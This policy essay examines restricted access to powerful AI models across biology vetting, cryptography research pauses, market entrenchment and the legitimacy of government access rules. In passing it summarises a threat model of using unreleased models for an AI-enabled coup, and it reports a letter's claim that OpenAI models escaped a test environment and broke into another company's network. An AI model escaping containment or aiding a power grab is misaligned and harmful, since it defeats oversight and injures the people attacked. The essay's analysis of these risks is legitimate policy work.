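Observatories turn away many astronomers who ask for telescope time, and few people would call this censorship. A virologist who is denied access to a restricted AI model can still use her laboratory, work with her colleagues and use every other model.

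But a tool can become necessary for competing in a field. Suppose two laboratories are each checking 200 possible vaccine designs. Without the model, the virologist checks four a week and needs 50 weeks. A rival with the model checks 20 a week and finishes in ten weeks, when she has checked only 40. The rival gets the publication and probably the next grant. Rawls distinguished a liberty from its worth to the person who holds it. The virologist's freedom to do research is now worth much less to her, even though nobody has forbidden her to do it.

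This reply doesn't entitle every researcher to every tool, since the same could be said of an expensive microscope. It is stronger when the tool has no close substitute and isn't scarce. An observatory has a limited number of clear nights, so it usually asks other astronomers to judge which proposals deserve them. But an AI developer can often serve one more laboratory for the price of the computing, so if the researcher can pay, the developer needs a safety reason to refuse her. The people who would receive the vaccine also have a claim to benefit from science, and they are worse off if her work takes 40 weeks longer.

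### How biologists get access

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its safeguard classifiers diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately diverted questions that were very likely harmless as a safety margin. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while Anthropic refined the classifier.

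In August Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Most of the improvement the company describes is in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Anthropic deliberately continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the virologist might have noticed little change. The 85% figure also doesn't show how many of the remaining diversions were mistakes. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives no figure for the problem, but acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

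Medical research can overlap with weapons research. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't get elsewhere. Switching models partway through a project may also make it impossible for another laboratory to reproduce the result. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record which model answered each question and to repeat important analyses.

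Both companies offer biologists other ways in, nearly all of them through an institution.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's general models for biological work |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Approved organisations with a business agreement; laboratories at US universities through a separate plan | OpenAI's most capable model for life sciences |
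| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals, by invitation only as of September | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards |
| Anthropic: team plan for scientists | Heads of academic or nonprofit laboratories, who can add their staff | Free or cheap subscriptions, limited to Opus-class models for biology and chemistry |

If the virologist runs her own laboratory, she can get the last of these, but it leaves out the models she wants. Anthropic is working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life scientists and has enrolled the first participants. Recipients of its rare-disease grants may also be eligible for exemptions from the biology classifiers, according to Anthropic (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an academic plan that covers only US universities, so her university would need a business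 agreement before it could request the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* announced a free plugin for everyone that connects OpenAI's models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. The plugin helps with finding data but doesn't include Rosalind.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an institution to promise that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against disloyal staff, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. The institution must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and pay certain legal costs if a violation harms someone else. OpenAI can suspend access "in its sole discretion". A large pharmaceutical company probably has most of the required arrangements already, while a small university may have to create them.

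OpenAI also requires that the research fit the institution's mission and stay within the uses described in its application. But scientists often change direction after an unexpected result. A virologist who notices an unexpected effect on the immune system may have to report the change and wait before she can ask the model about it. The committee considers the choice of aims and methods part of freedom of research, so approving broad fields of work would restrict her less than approving one narrow project.

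### The dispute over bird flu papers

In 2011 and 2012, scientists and governments argued about a similar restriction on a dangerous written method. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Health authorities had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases by then, but more than half of those patients had died.

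The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Officials would pass those details to researchers and health authorities with a legitimate need. The board could only advise, so the decision remained with the journals, which waited to see whether the government could make such a system work.

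In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, many of them flu researchers. They concluded that no one could quickly set up a way to decide who should see the details, and they favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, backing publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The new versions explained the risks and benefits more clearly, and health officials could use the results to look for similar mutations in wild viruses. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence, which he applied for under protest and received. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. Flu researchers had voluntarily paused such experiments, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year.

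The plan to share the methods selectively resembled today's vetting programmes but was harder to carry out. Anyone who received the missing pages could have copied them and passed them on, whereas a hosted model stays with its developer. The officials also had to devise their vetting when two papers were already finished, while a developer can prepare its vetting before releasing a model.

### When inquiry itself may be limited

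The philosopher Philip Kitcher denies that freedom of inquiry is a basic right. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argues that we value it because knowledge helps people choose and pursue their own plans for life. If an investigation would make this much harder for people who are already disadvantaged, the usual reason for protecting it no longer applies. His main example is research into whether a disadvantaged group has less natural ability. The public tends to overrate weak evidence for a prejudice it already holds, and the group suffers most of the harm if the finding is wrong. Kitcher concludes that researchers should refrain from such work, but he opposes banning it by law, partly because many people would assume that officials were hiding the truth.

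Kitcher's reasoning extends to dangerous biology, since an epidemic would end many people's plans altogether. But the harm in his example comes from people believing a result, whereas the harm in dangerous biology comes from someone using a method. A developer can therefore often keep the method from dangerous people without anyone having to stop studying the question.

The bioethicist Michael Selgelid is more concerned with who should judge the danger. "A Tale of Two Studies" (2007) discusses a mousepox virus that researchers had accidentally made deadlier and a poliovirus that others had built from DNA ordered by post. Selgelid argues that scientists are badly placed to weigh such risks alone because they usually lack security training and can't see classified information about who is trying to make weapons. Governments have that information but may censor too much, so he wants oversight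 that combines both kinds of expertise. The advisory board in the H5N1 case had both kinds but still reversed itself within four months, so mixed expertise doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

### The dispute over AI and cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and medical records secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, openly described two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the work because engineers were then choosing "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, so it was the ideal time to discover which ones were weak.

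Later discoveries were more sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the laboratories had been telling officials about their progress since the summer. The laboratories hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

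Accounts of the pause differ. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused such research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The companies said in it that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

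Those measures limit what the companies publish and how people use their tools. A pause stops the inquiry itself, which is what the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People have good reason to trust a cipher only if skilled attackers have tried to break it and failed.
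2. Nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories.
3. Slowing legitimate research therefore won't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, and defenders will know less about them.
4. Researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a weakness, but they should keep looking.

Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest that the article discloses.

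Events so far mostly support her. Because the laboratories had found the weaknesses, the NSA could urge a faster move to post-quantum methods on 2 December. Google and Mozilla then sped up their plans, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward by years, to the first half of 2027. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap holds for cryptography, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead.

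Her third step is open to challenge, though. An adversary who steals a result gets it sooner than one who has to discover it, and nobody can steal research that hasn't been done. Once engineers know they must replace a cipher, a faster attack on it may also help thieves more than defenders until the replacement is finished. These are reasons for a short pause in research on the ciphers being replaced. They don't apply to the replacements, which need as many attempts to break them as possible before hospitals and banks depend on them. On 30 November, Anthropic published research of that kind on the lattice mathematics behind several post-quantum methods, so its cryptography work may not have stopped completely, unless it had finished those papers before the pause.

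The NSA is considering stricter rules, which Reuters' sources said could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and let the agency see significant findings first. The government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide who sees what in this field, and calls encryption a special case.

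Altman has a point that officials may know about threats that researchers don't, as Selgelid also argued. But the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. With a first look, the agency would learn about a flaw before the people whose data the flaw exposes. Its December warning shows that it doesn't always choose secrecy, but outsiders can't tell what it has held back. A private request from an intelligence agency would also be unlikely to meet the Covenant's condition that limits have a basis in law. The United States isn't bound by that condition, but if it published a rule with an end date, researchers could see what they may study and could challenge the rule.

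Cryptographers outside the AI companies face a different restriction, because the joint statement doesn't offer them a vetted route around the new safeguards. A university team can still attack a cipher with its own ideas or an open-weight model, so it keeps its freedom to inquire. But if the safeguards block its tests of a new standard because they resemble an attack on a bank, the team will have to run those tests with weaker tools than the companies' own researchers have.

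## Whether restricted access entrenches leading firms and institutions

When a developer limits what outside cryptographers can ask its models, its own researchers keep tools that nobody else has. The limit may protect the public, but it also widens the developer's lead. A leading firm is entrenched when rivals can't catch up even by working harder or building a better product, for example because they lack access to something they need. Restrictions can have this effect without anyone intending it. A rule that protects hospital patients, for instance, could also influence which security company the hospital hires.

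### Admitted firms and their rivals

If only one of two companies selling security software to hospitals has early access to a powerful hacking model, it can repair its product months before its rival and tell customers so. After Project Glasswing launched, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, one of the partners, wrote that Anthropic was helping to give defenders "the superior stack", according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

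A paper from Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, argues that early access of this kind distorts markets when developers don't explain their choices. A company left out can't tell whether the developer considered it too risky, thought it irrelevant or didn't know anyone there. If a competitor gets access, customers may switch to it for reasons unrelated to either product's merits. The paper proposes public rules on who qualifies, what participants must do and in what order they get access. It models these rules on the standards for reporting software flaws, which ended years of conflict between researchers and companies.

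All four authors work for Comcast, an American cable company that isn't among the launch partners Anthropic named, so they may have an interest in wider access. The paper also gives no example of a customer who switched.

Mosk's study of disclosed flaws comes closest to measuring whether restricted access entrenches leading firms. Its most relevant comparison is with large firms outside China, because an American security company competes mainly with other Western ones. The increase in disclosures was smaller in that comparison, about 40%, and it doesn't show that admitted firms sold more.

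Share prices also give no clear evidence that investors valued early access. On 9 April, two days after the Glasswing announcement, shares in two named partners fell, CrowdStrike by 7.5% and Palo Alto Networks by 3.9%. Two security companies that Anthropic hadn't named also fell, Zscaler by 11.4% and SentinelOne by 5.4%. The partners lost less on average (5.7% against 8.4%), but four companies on one day are weak evidence, and SentinelOne fell less than CrowdStrike. More than 40 unnamed organisations also had the model, so Zscaler and SentinelOne may have had it too. Nobody seems to have published a formal study that separates the effect of access from that of other news.

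The fall across the whole group suggests that investors were instead worried that AI would replace some of what security companies sell. If so, the main winner might be the AI developer rather than the firms given access.

### When the gatekeeper also competes

Anthropic sells a product that uses Mythos 5 to scan customers' code, so it competes with some of the security companies that want the model. A developer that refuses to sell to a rival loses the rival's fee but may win its customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson 2026) models this choice. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a rival pays the developer $2 million a year and serves 1,000 hospitals. If refusing the rival would bring the developer 150 of those hospitals, at a profit of $20,000 each, it gains $3 million and loses the $2 million fee. If only 50 would switch, it gains just $1 million and does better to keep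 selling.

Reserving a stronger model for chosen partners is a more powerful version of the same tactic. Besanson measures it with two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is the difference between the reserved model's score and the best public model's score, divided by the reserved model's score. The exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't get the reserved model. Besanson lists four signs that a regulator should step in, and one is that τ × κ exceeds 0.2 and the developer hasn't explained itself adequately.

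The gap for Mythos Preview can be calculated from a US government test of skill at exploiting flaws. Mythos scored 57.2 and Anthropic's best public model scored 38.1, so τ = (57.2 − 38.1) / 57.2 = 0.33. Besanson sets κ at 0.95, so the product of τ and κ is about 0.32. The true κ was closer to 1, since Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and had given about 50 organisations access.

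A developer with a high score could profit from shutting rivals out, but may not be trying to. Besanson would presume a restriction legitimate if the developer publishes the restriction's purpose in advance, admits everyone with a comparable need, and publishes and periodically reviews the technical conditions for wider release. Besanson judges that Glasswing met these requirements in April, partly because its partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic.

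That assessment seems generous. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA have all invested in Anthropic, so admitting them is weak evidence that it treats competitors fairly. They are also obvious choices on safety grounds, because so many people use their software. Anthropic itself estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need such tools, so it is hard to say that it admitted everyone with a comparable need. Besanson also assumes that the advantage lasts until the developer releases the model, but Z.ai published a similar one within five months.

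Developers have refused competitors before, for openly commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. That August it cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken terms against using Claude to build competing products, though it kept access open for safety tests. Neither decision was a safety restriction, but both show that a developer will sometimes give up sales to avoid helping a rival. A vetting programme gives developers another way to refuse rivals access.

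If a developer refuses a company access, the company might turn to competition law. Some American lawyers argue that a monopolist must sell rivals an input they can't do without, but *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) calls this one of the most controversial areas of competition law. Opponents fear that forced sharing would discourage companies from developing valuable technology. It isn't clear whether anyone has complained to a competition authority about Glasswing. A ruling would probably come too late to help, since Besanson estimates that antitrust cases take five to ten years.

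### The cost of qualifying

Much of the cost of vetting is fixed, so small applicants pay more per user. Suppose the certificates, company-controlled devices and staff time for one of the higher tiers cost $60,000. A firm with 75 approved users pays $800 for each, while a firm with three pays $20,000. The small firm must either charge its clients more or do without the model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes what applicants spend, and there seems to be no independent estimate.

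Research on privacy law suggests it is reasonable to worry that restricting access will entrench leading firms. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring visits, before and after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of these companies by 15% for European visitors. Although the law was not designed to help large firms, websites were more likely to drop small companies than large ones, and a standard measure of concentration rose by 17%. The change may not have lasted, and vetting differs from a privacy law.

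### Rules that only the largest laboratories have read

Large developers can also gain by helping to shape the rules. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) reports that officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a younger developer, on 19 May, two weeks before President Trump signed the order on reviewing advanced models. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework in the same week as the order, while its chief executive was meeting congressional leaders. Anyone can read and criticise that proposal, but the government's framework is harder to judge because it is secret.

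On 4 August the White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies attended. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in early September to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it.

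On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted it to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees.

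Secrecy about government reviews could entrench leading firms. A laboratory that knows what officials will test can prepare for it, while others have to guess. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a concern that companies officials didn't brief may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Those companies could then lose business if customers come to see a review as government approval.

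The framework's reported exemption for open-weight models could help or hurt their makers. It spares them a review that might delay a release, which could help smaller developers catch up. But some developers told Nolan that customers might prefer "government-approved" closed models. No sales figures yet show which effect is larger. Publishing the criteria would let a small developer find out whether it can submit a model, without revealing how to defeat a particular test.

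### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that withholds a model from the public can keep using it, including to build the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use therefore shapes which public models will exist and when, though outsiders can't examine that use. The paper finds that current rules leave gaps, partly because a company can describe everyday internal use as research.

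*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about whether laboratories would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected laboratories to keep such models internal and four expected public release. One thought a laboratory would keep its best model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it, partly because rivals could copy any model they were able to use. But participants mentioned pressures towards release, such as the need to earn money.

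A developer could widen its lead by using a withheld model internally. If two developers start level and one uses a withheld model that makes its research one and a half times as fast, after six months it will have done nine months' work and will lead by three months. If both could use the model, they would still be level. This is the most direct way for a safety restriction to help the developer that imposes it, because the developer's own staff can still use the model while rivals cannot.

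Two recent measures slightly limit internal use. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). In the example above, this wait removes seven days of extra progress. The federal framework would reportedly also limit employees' access to a model during a review of up to 30 days, which would remove up to 15 more. The second measure would mainly burden the leading laboratories, so not everything in the framework favours them.

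Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. Such reports would show outsiders how large the gap in access is, but wouldn't close it.

### Exclusive access and political power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the worry from markets to politics in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a country today needs help from many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could replace much of that help and so remove the check. They fear AI systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, and they also fear exclusive access, which could lead to a seizure of power as follows:

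1. AI takes over much of the work of AI research, and one project moves far ahead of the rest.
2. The few people who control the project use its unreleased models for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.
3. Everyone who might stop them, including courts, legislators and rival companies, has only weaker models.
4. The group uses this advantage to gain more power until it can take control of the state.

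Their remedies include rules that forbid AI systems from helping anyone seize power illegally, audits for hidden loyalties, and more openness about what models can do and how developers use their computing power. They also propose that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has sole access to them.

This forecast depends on one project getting far ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lead of a few months gives limited scope for a coup while models improve at an ordinary pace, but more if AI makes research many times faster.

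The entrenchment argument is strongest against a developer keeping a capability to itself. Sharing the capability with 200 organisations makes it much less exclusive, as long as they don't all answer to the same company or government. The argument doesn't require public release, because rival developers, legislatures and outside auditors could be given the capability without releasing it to everyone, including thieves.

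### Who gains from open release

Restriction can also hurt the developers that impose it, because they lose sales and some of the customers they refuse will buy elsewhere. In August, senators warned in a letter that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models if it seemed that access to American ones could be cut off suddenly (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Some American firms have already moved work to Chinese models because they cost less, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

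Investors don't always treat restraint as a loss. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose in November on news that it was holding back its next model. Investors may have thought the company could withstand the delay, or that better safeguards would protect its business later. The rise doesn't show that they expected the pause to keep rivals out.

Outsiders also benefit when admitted firms repair shared software. If a browser's maker uses early access to fix flaws in its browser, that can make a small hospital using it safer. But if early access also makes that maker more dominant, the hospital may later have fewer suppliers to choose from.

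Open release would preserve most of the advantage that richer institutions have, because a large model takes a lot of computing power to run even when it is free to download. If one thorough search for flaws costs $1,000, a hospital with $10,000 can run ten, while a bank with $10 million can run 10,000. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* argues that investors should focus less on which model ranks highest than on who owns what is needed to use it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the combined share of the three largest cloud companies at 63%, so these companies may profit whichever model people run.

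But open models seem to make the market more competitive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that closed developers cut their prices after each major open release. The paper measures concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage market share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The score for services that run language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086. The paper warns that the gains may go mostly to users of cheap models while the best models remain too expensive for many.

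These figures cover AI services in general, so they can't show whether restricted access has entrenched anyone in the much smaller market for advanced hacking tools, where one developer had a clear lead for some months in 2026.

### Telling a safety rule from a protective one

A restriction can be profitable for a developer that sincerely fears misuse, and it can protect patients even if the developer adopted it to weaken a rival. Intent matters when deciding whether to blame or punish the developer. But an excluded firm loses the same business whatever the developer's intent, so the case for changing the restriction depends on what it does.

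Developers rarely write down a wish to harm competitors, so outsiders have to infer it from what they do. For example, a security company might want to build a scanner like Anthropic's own, in which customers receive repairs but can't instruct the model. Anthropic's safety argument for that design applies equally to a competitor's version, so if Anthropic refused a competitor with equally good security, safety wouldn't explain the refusal. So far, Anthropic is working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products, which is evidence against a wish to harm competitors.

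If anyone can download an equally capable model and a developer still denies its competitors access to its own, the developer is probably protecting its sales.

A regulator could test directly for bias against competitors by comparing pairs of applicants. The two applicants in each pair would have similar security controls and do similar work, but only one would sell something that competes with the developer. Suppose the developer makes the same decision for both applicants in 26 of 50 pairs, refuses only the competitor in 20, and refuses only the other applicant in four. If competition made no difference, a result at least this lopsided against competitors would occur about once in 1,300 such tests. The developer might answer that competitors are more likely to copy its model and run the copy without safeguards. That is a real danger, but the developer should have to show evidence of it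 for each company it refused.

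## Who has the authority to decide on access

If a developer may be protecting its own sales when it refuses a competitor access, someone else should be able to check the decision. A government could do this, but it also needs the right to decide and a way for people to challenge its decisions. A sensible refusal can still come from someone with no right to impose it, just as a passer-by who correctly spots a dangerous driver can't take away the driver's licence.

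### What makes a refusal legitimate

Power is legitimate when its holder has the right to make rules and the people subject to those rules have reason to accept even the ones they dislike. "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, proposes a standard for international bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They argue that an institution can make some unjust decisions and still be legitimate, because people who waited for a perfect institution would have none. But it must respect basic human rights, follow its own procedures, and give outsiders enough information to hold it to account. Its legitimacy also becomes doubtful if a realistic alternative would do much better.

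In "Power and AI" (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what a power is for, how its holder exercises it, and whether that holder is the right one to have it. A power with a good purpose, such as protecting patients, can still be exercised badly or held by the wrong party.

For someone refused access to an AI model, these accounts suggest six conditions:

- **Mandate:** the decision-maker's power comes from law or from the consent of those it binds.
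- **Public rules:** applicants can read the criteria before they apply.
- **Reasons:** the explanation is specific enough for the applicant to answer it.
- **Consistency:** similar applicants get similar decisions.
- **Appeal:** someone who didn't make the first decision can reverse it.
- **Accountability:** the decision-maker answers to the people affected, including those an attack would hurt.

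An emergency can excuse a delay in meeting some of these conditions. An official who expects an attack tonight can't hold a hearing before acting, but can give reasons next week.

### Companies as licensing authorities

OpenAI and Anthropic resemble licensing authorities when they set the conditions under which security professionals can use the best tools and monitor those professionals afterwards. The resemblance matters more when applicants have few alternatives. A developer might reply that it isn't governing anyone, since it owns a product and chooses its customers, as any shop does. That is a fair answer from a shop that won't sell someone a hammer, because the customer can buy one elsewhere, but it is less convincing from these two companies.

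The companies do have a good claim to make the first decision. They have tested their models and can see attempts at misuse. They may have to pay if a victim sues, although the law on when a developer is liable for a user's crime is largely unsettled. They can also act quickly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview eight weeks before the president signed an order on the subject. If governments alone had been able to restrict the model, thieves might have had access to it from the first day.

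A developer that knows its model well can still make mistakes, though. A letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff recounts that in July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. According to the letter, the victim had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because American models' refusals, which were meant to stop attackers, got in the way.

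The companies' authority comes from owning the models and from the terms that users accept. Accepting those terms is meaningful consent if users can easily go elsewhere, but less so if both leading developers require similar checks. That consent also doesn't cover the hospital's patients, who haven't accepted any terms.

The companies do best at publishing their rules, though they can change them whenever they like. They do worse at giving reasons for their decisions and allowing appeals. Without figures on refusals, outsiders can't judge whether the companies are consistent.

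Accountability is also weak, because a developer answers mainly to its owners and customers. It loses one subscription if it wrongly refuses a hospital but may face a scandal if it admits a thief. Even a developer with no wish to harm competitors therefore has a reason to refuse too many people.

### Why constitutional rights rarely bind companies

If a US government agency took away the security officer's professional licence without a hearing, she could argue that it had violated the Constitution. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar the federal and state governments from taking someone's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". These amendments don't apply to most decisions by private companies, even powerful ones.

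In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania woman complained that her electricity company had cut her off without notice or a hearing. The state heavily regulated the company, which may have had a monopoly in her area. The Supreme Court still ruled against her because the company, not the state, had made the decision. An AI developer with several competitors would have an even stronger defence against a similar complaint.

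The usual justification is that only governments can tax and imprison people, and that companies have freedoms of their own, including some choice of customers. Legislatures can still impose duties on companies through ordinary law. American civil rights law forbids businesses from refusing a contract because of someone's race. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to human review of some significant decisions made by software alone, though it isn't clear whether refusing someone access to an AI model would be significant enough.

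US courts may treat a private company's refusal of service as the government's own act if officials compelled it. If the White House ordered OpenAI to cut off a hospital's access, the hospital might have a constitutional claim. It would have to prove that the White House made the decision and that the hospital had a protected interest in access. The protected interest would be difficult to show. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), for example, the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a security clearance.

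### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after declining to sign a very similar draft. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was that the period of early government access fell from 90 days to 30. The order sets out this process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models cross it and so become "covered frontier models".
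2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners.

Under the executive order, the government gets access to a model first, then trusted partners, and then the public. Developers don't have to take part. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the order relies on incentives and doesn't make release conditional on government approval.

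The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because the disclaimer covers only that section and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. One of those powers is export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days later to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Export control decisions are also hard to appeal, because Congress exempted most of them from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies.

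The White House told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". This is a better aim than only screening out dangerous users. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so a rural hospital that gets no help can't sue under it.

### From a voluntary request to a list of approved users

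OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, more than a month before officials finished the framework that the order required. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI didn't name, got the model and that the administration approved them. OpenAI's announcement was vaguer, saying that their participation "has been shared with the government". A company that wanted access but didn't get it couldn't tell whether to complain to OpenAI or to the White House.

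The delay lasted twelve days. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, summed up the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." Twelve days of caution may have been reasonable for such a capable model, but there was no published rule against which anyone could check the choice of customers.

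In July, CNBC reported that officials were choosing who could use new models. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, described a new programme called Gold Eagle as a central body with authority over which partners get access. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the partner lists of Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. The June order had called for a clearinghouse like Gold Eagle to coordinate finding and repairing software flaws, but did not give it power over access. If the reports are right, Gold Eagle gained that power without a public decision to grant it.

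The reports rely on unnamed sources, and the White House denies approving releases. But a government could leave the release date to the company and still choose the first users.

The August framework didn't publicly settle who decides on access. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026), though a White House official said many more companies were involved. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A source told Nolan that it doesn't clearly define either term, and that a mix of officials would run the reviews instead of a single agency. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners were, or whether a foreign government could become one.

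The NSA's role has meanwhile become more prominent. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part in the tests (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Since September, the government has changed who coordinates its AI policy but hasn't published the rules. On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no sign that CISA was involved, although the June order had asked CISA to help hospitals. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that the president hadn't said what powers the force would have.

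Officials and legislators also disagree about whether the system should remain voluntary. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulation and called for closer work with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Two weeks later, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

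### How the government's role compares with the companies'

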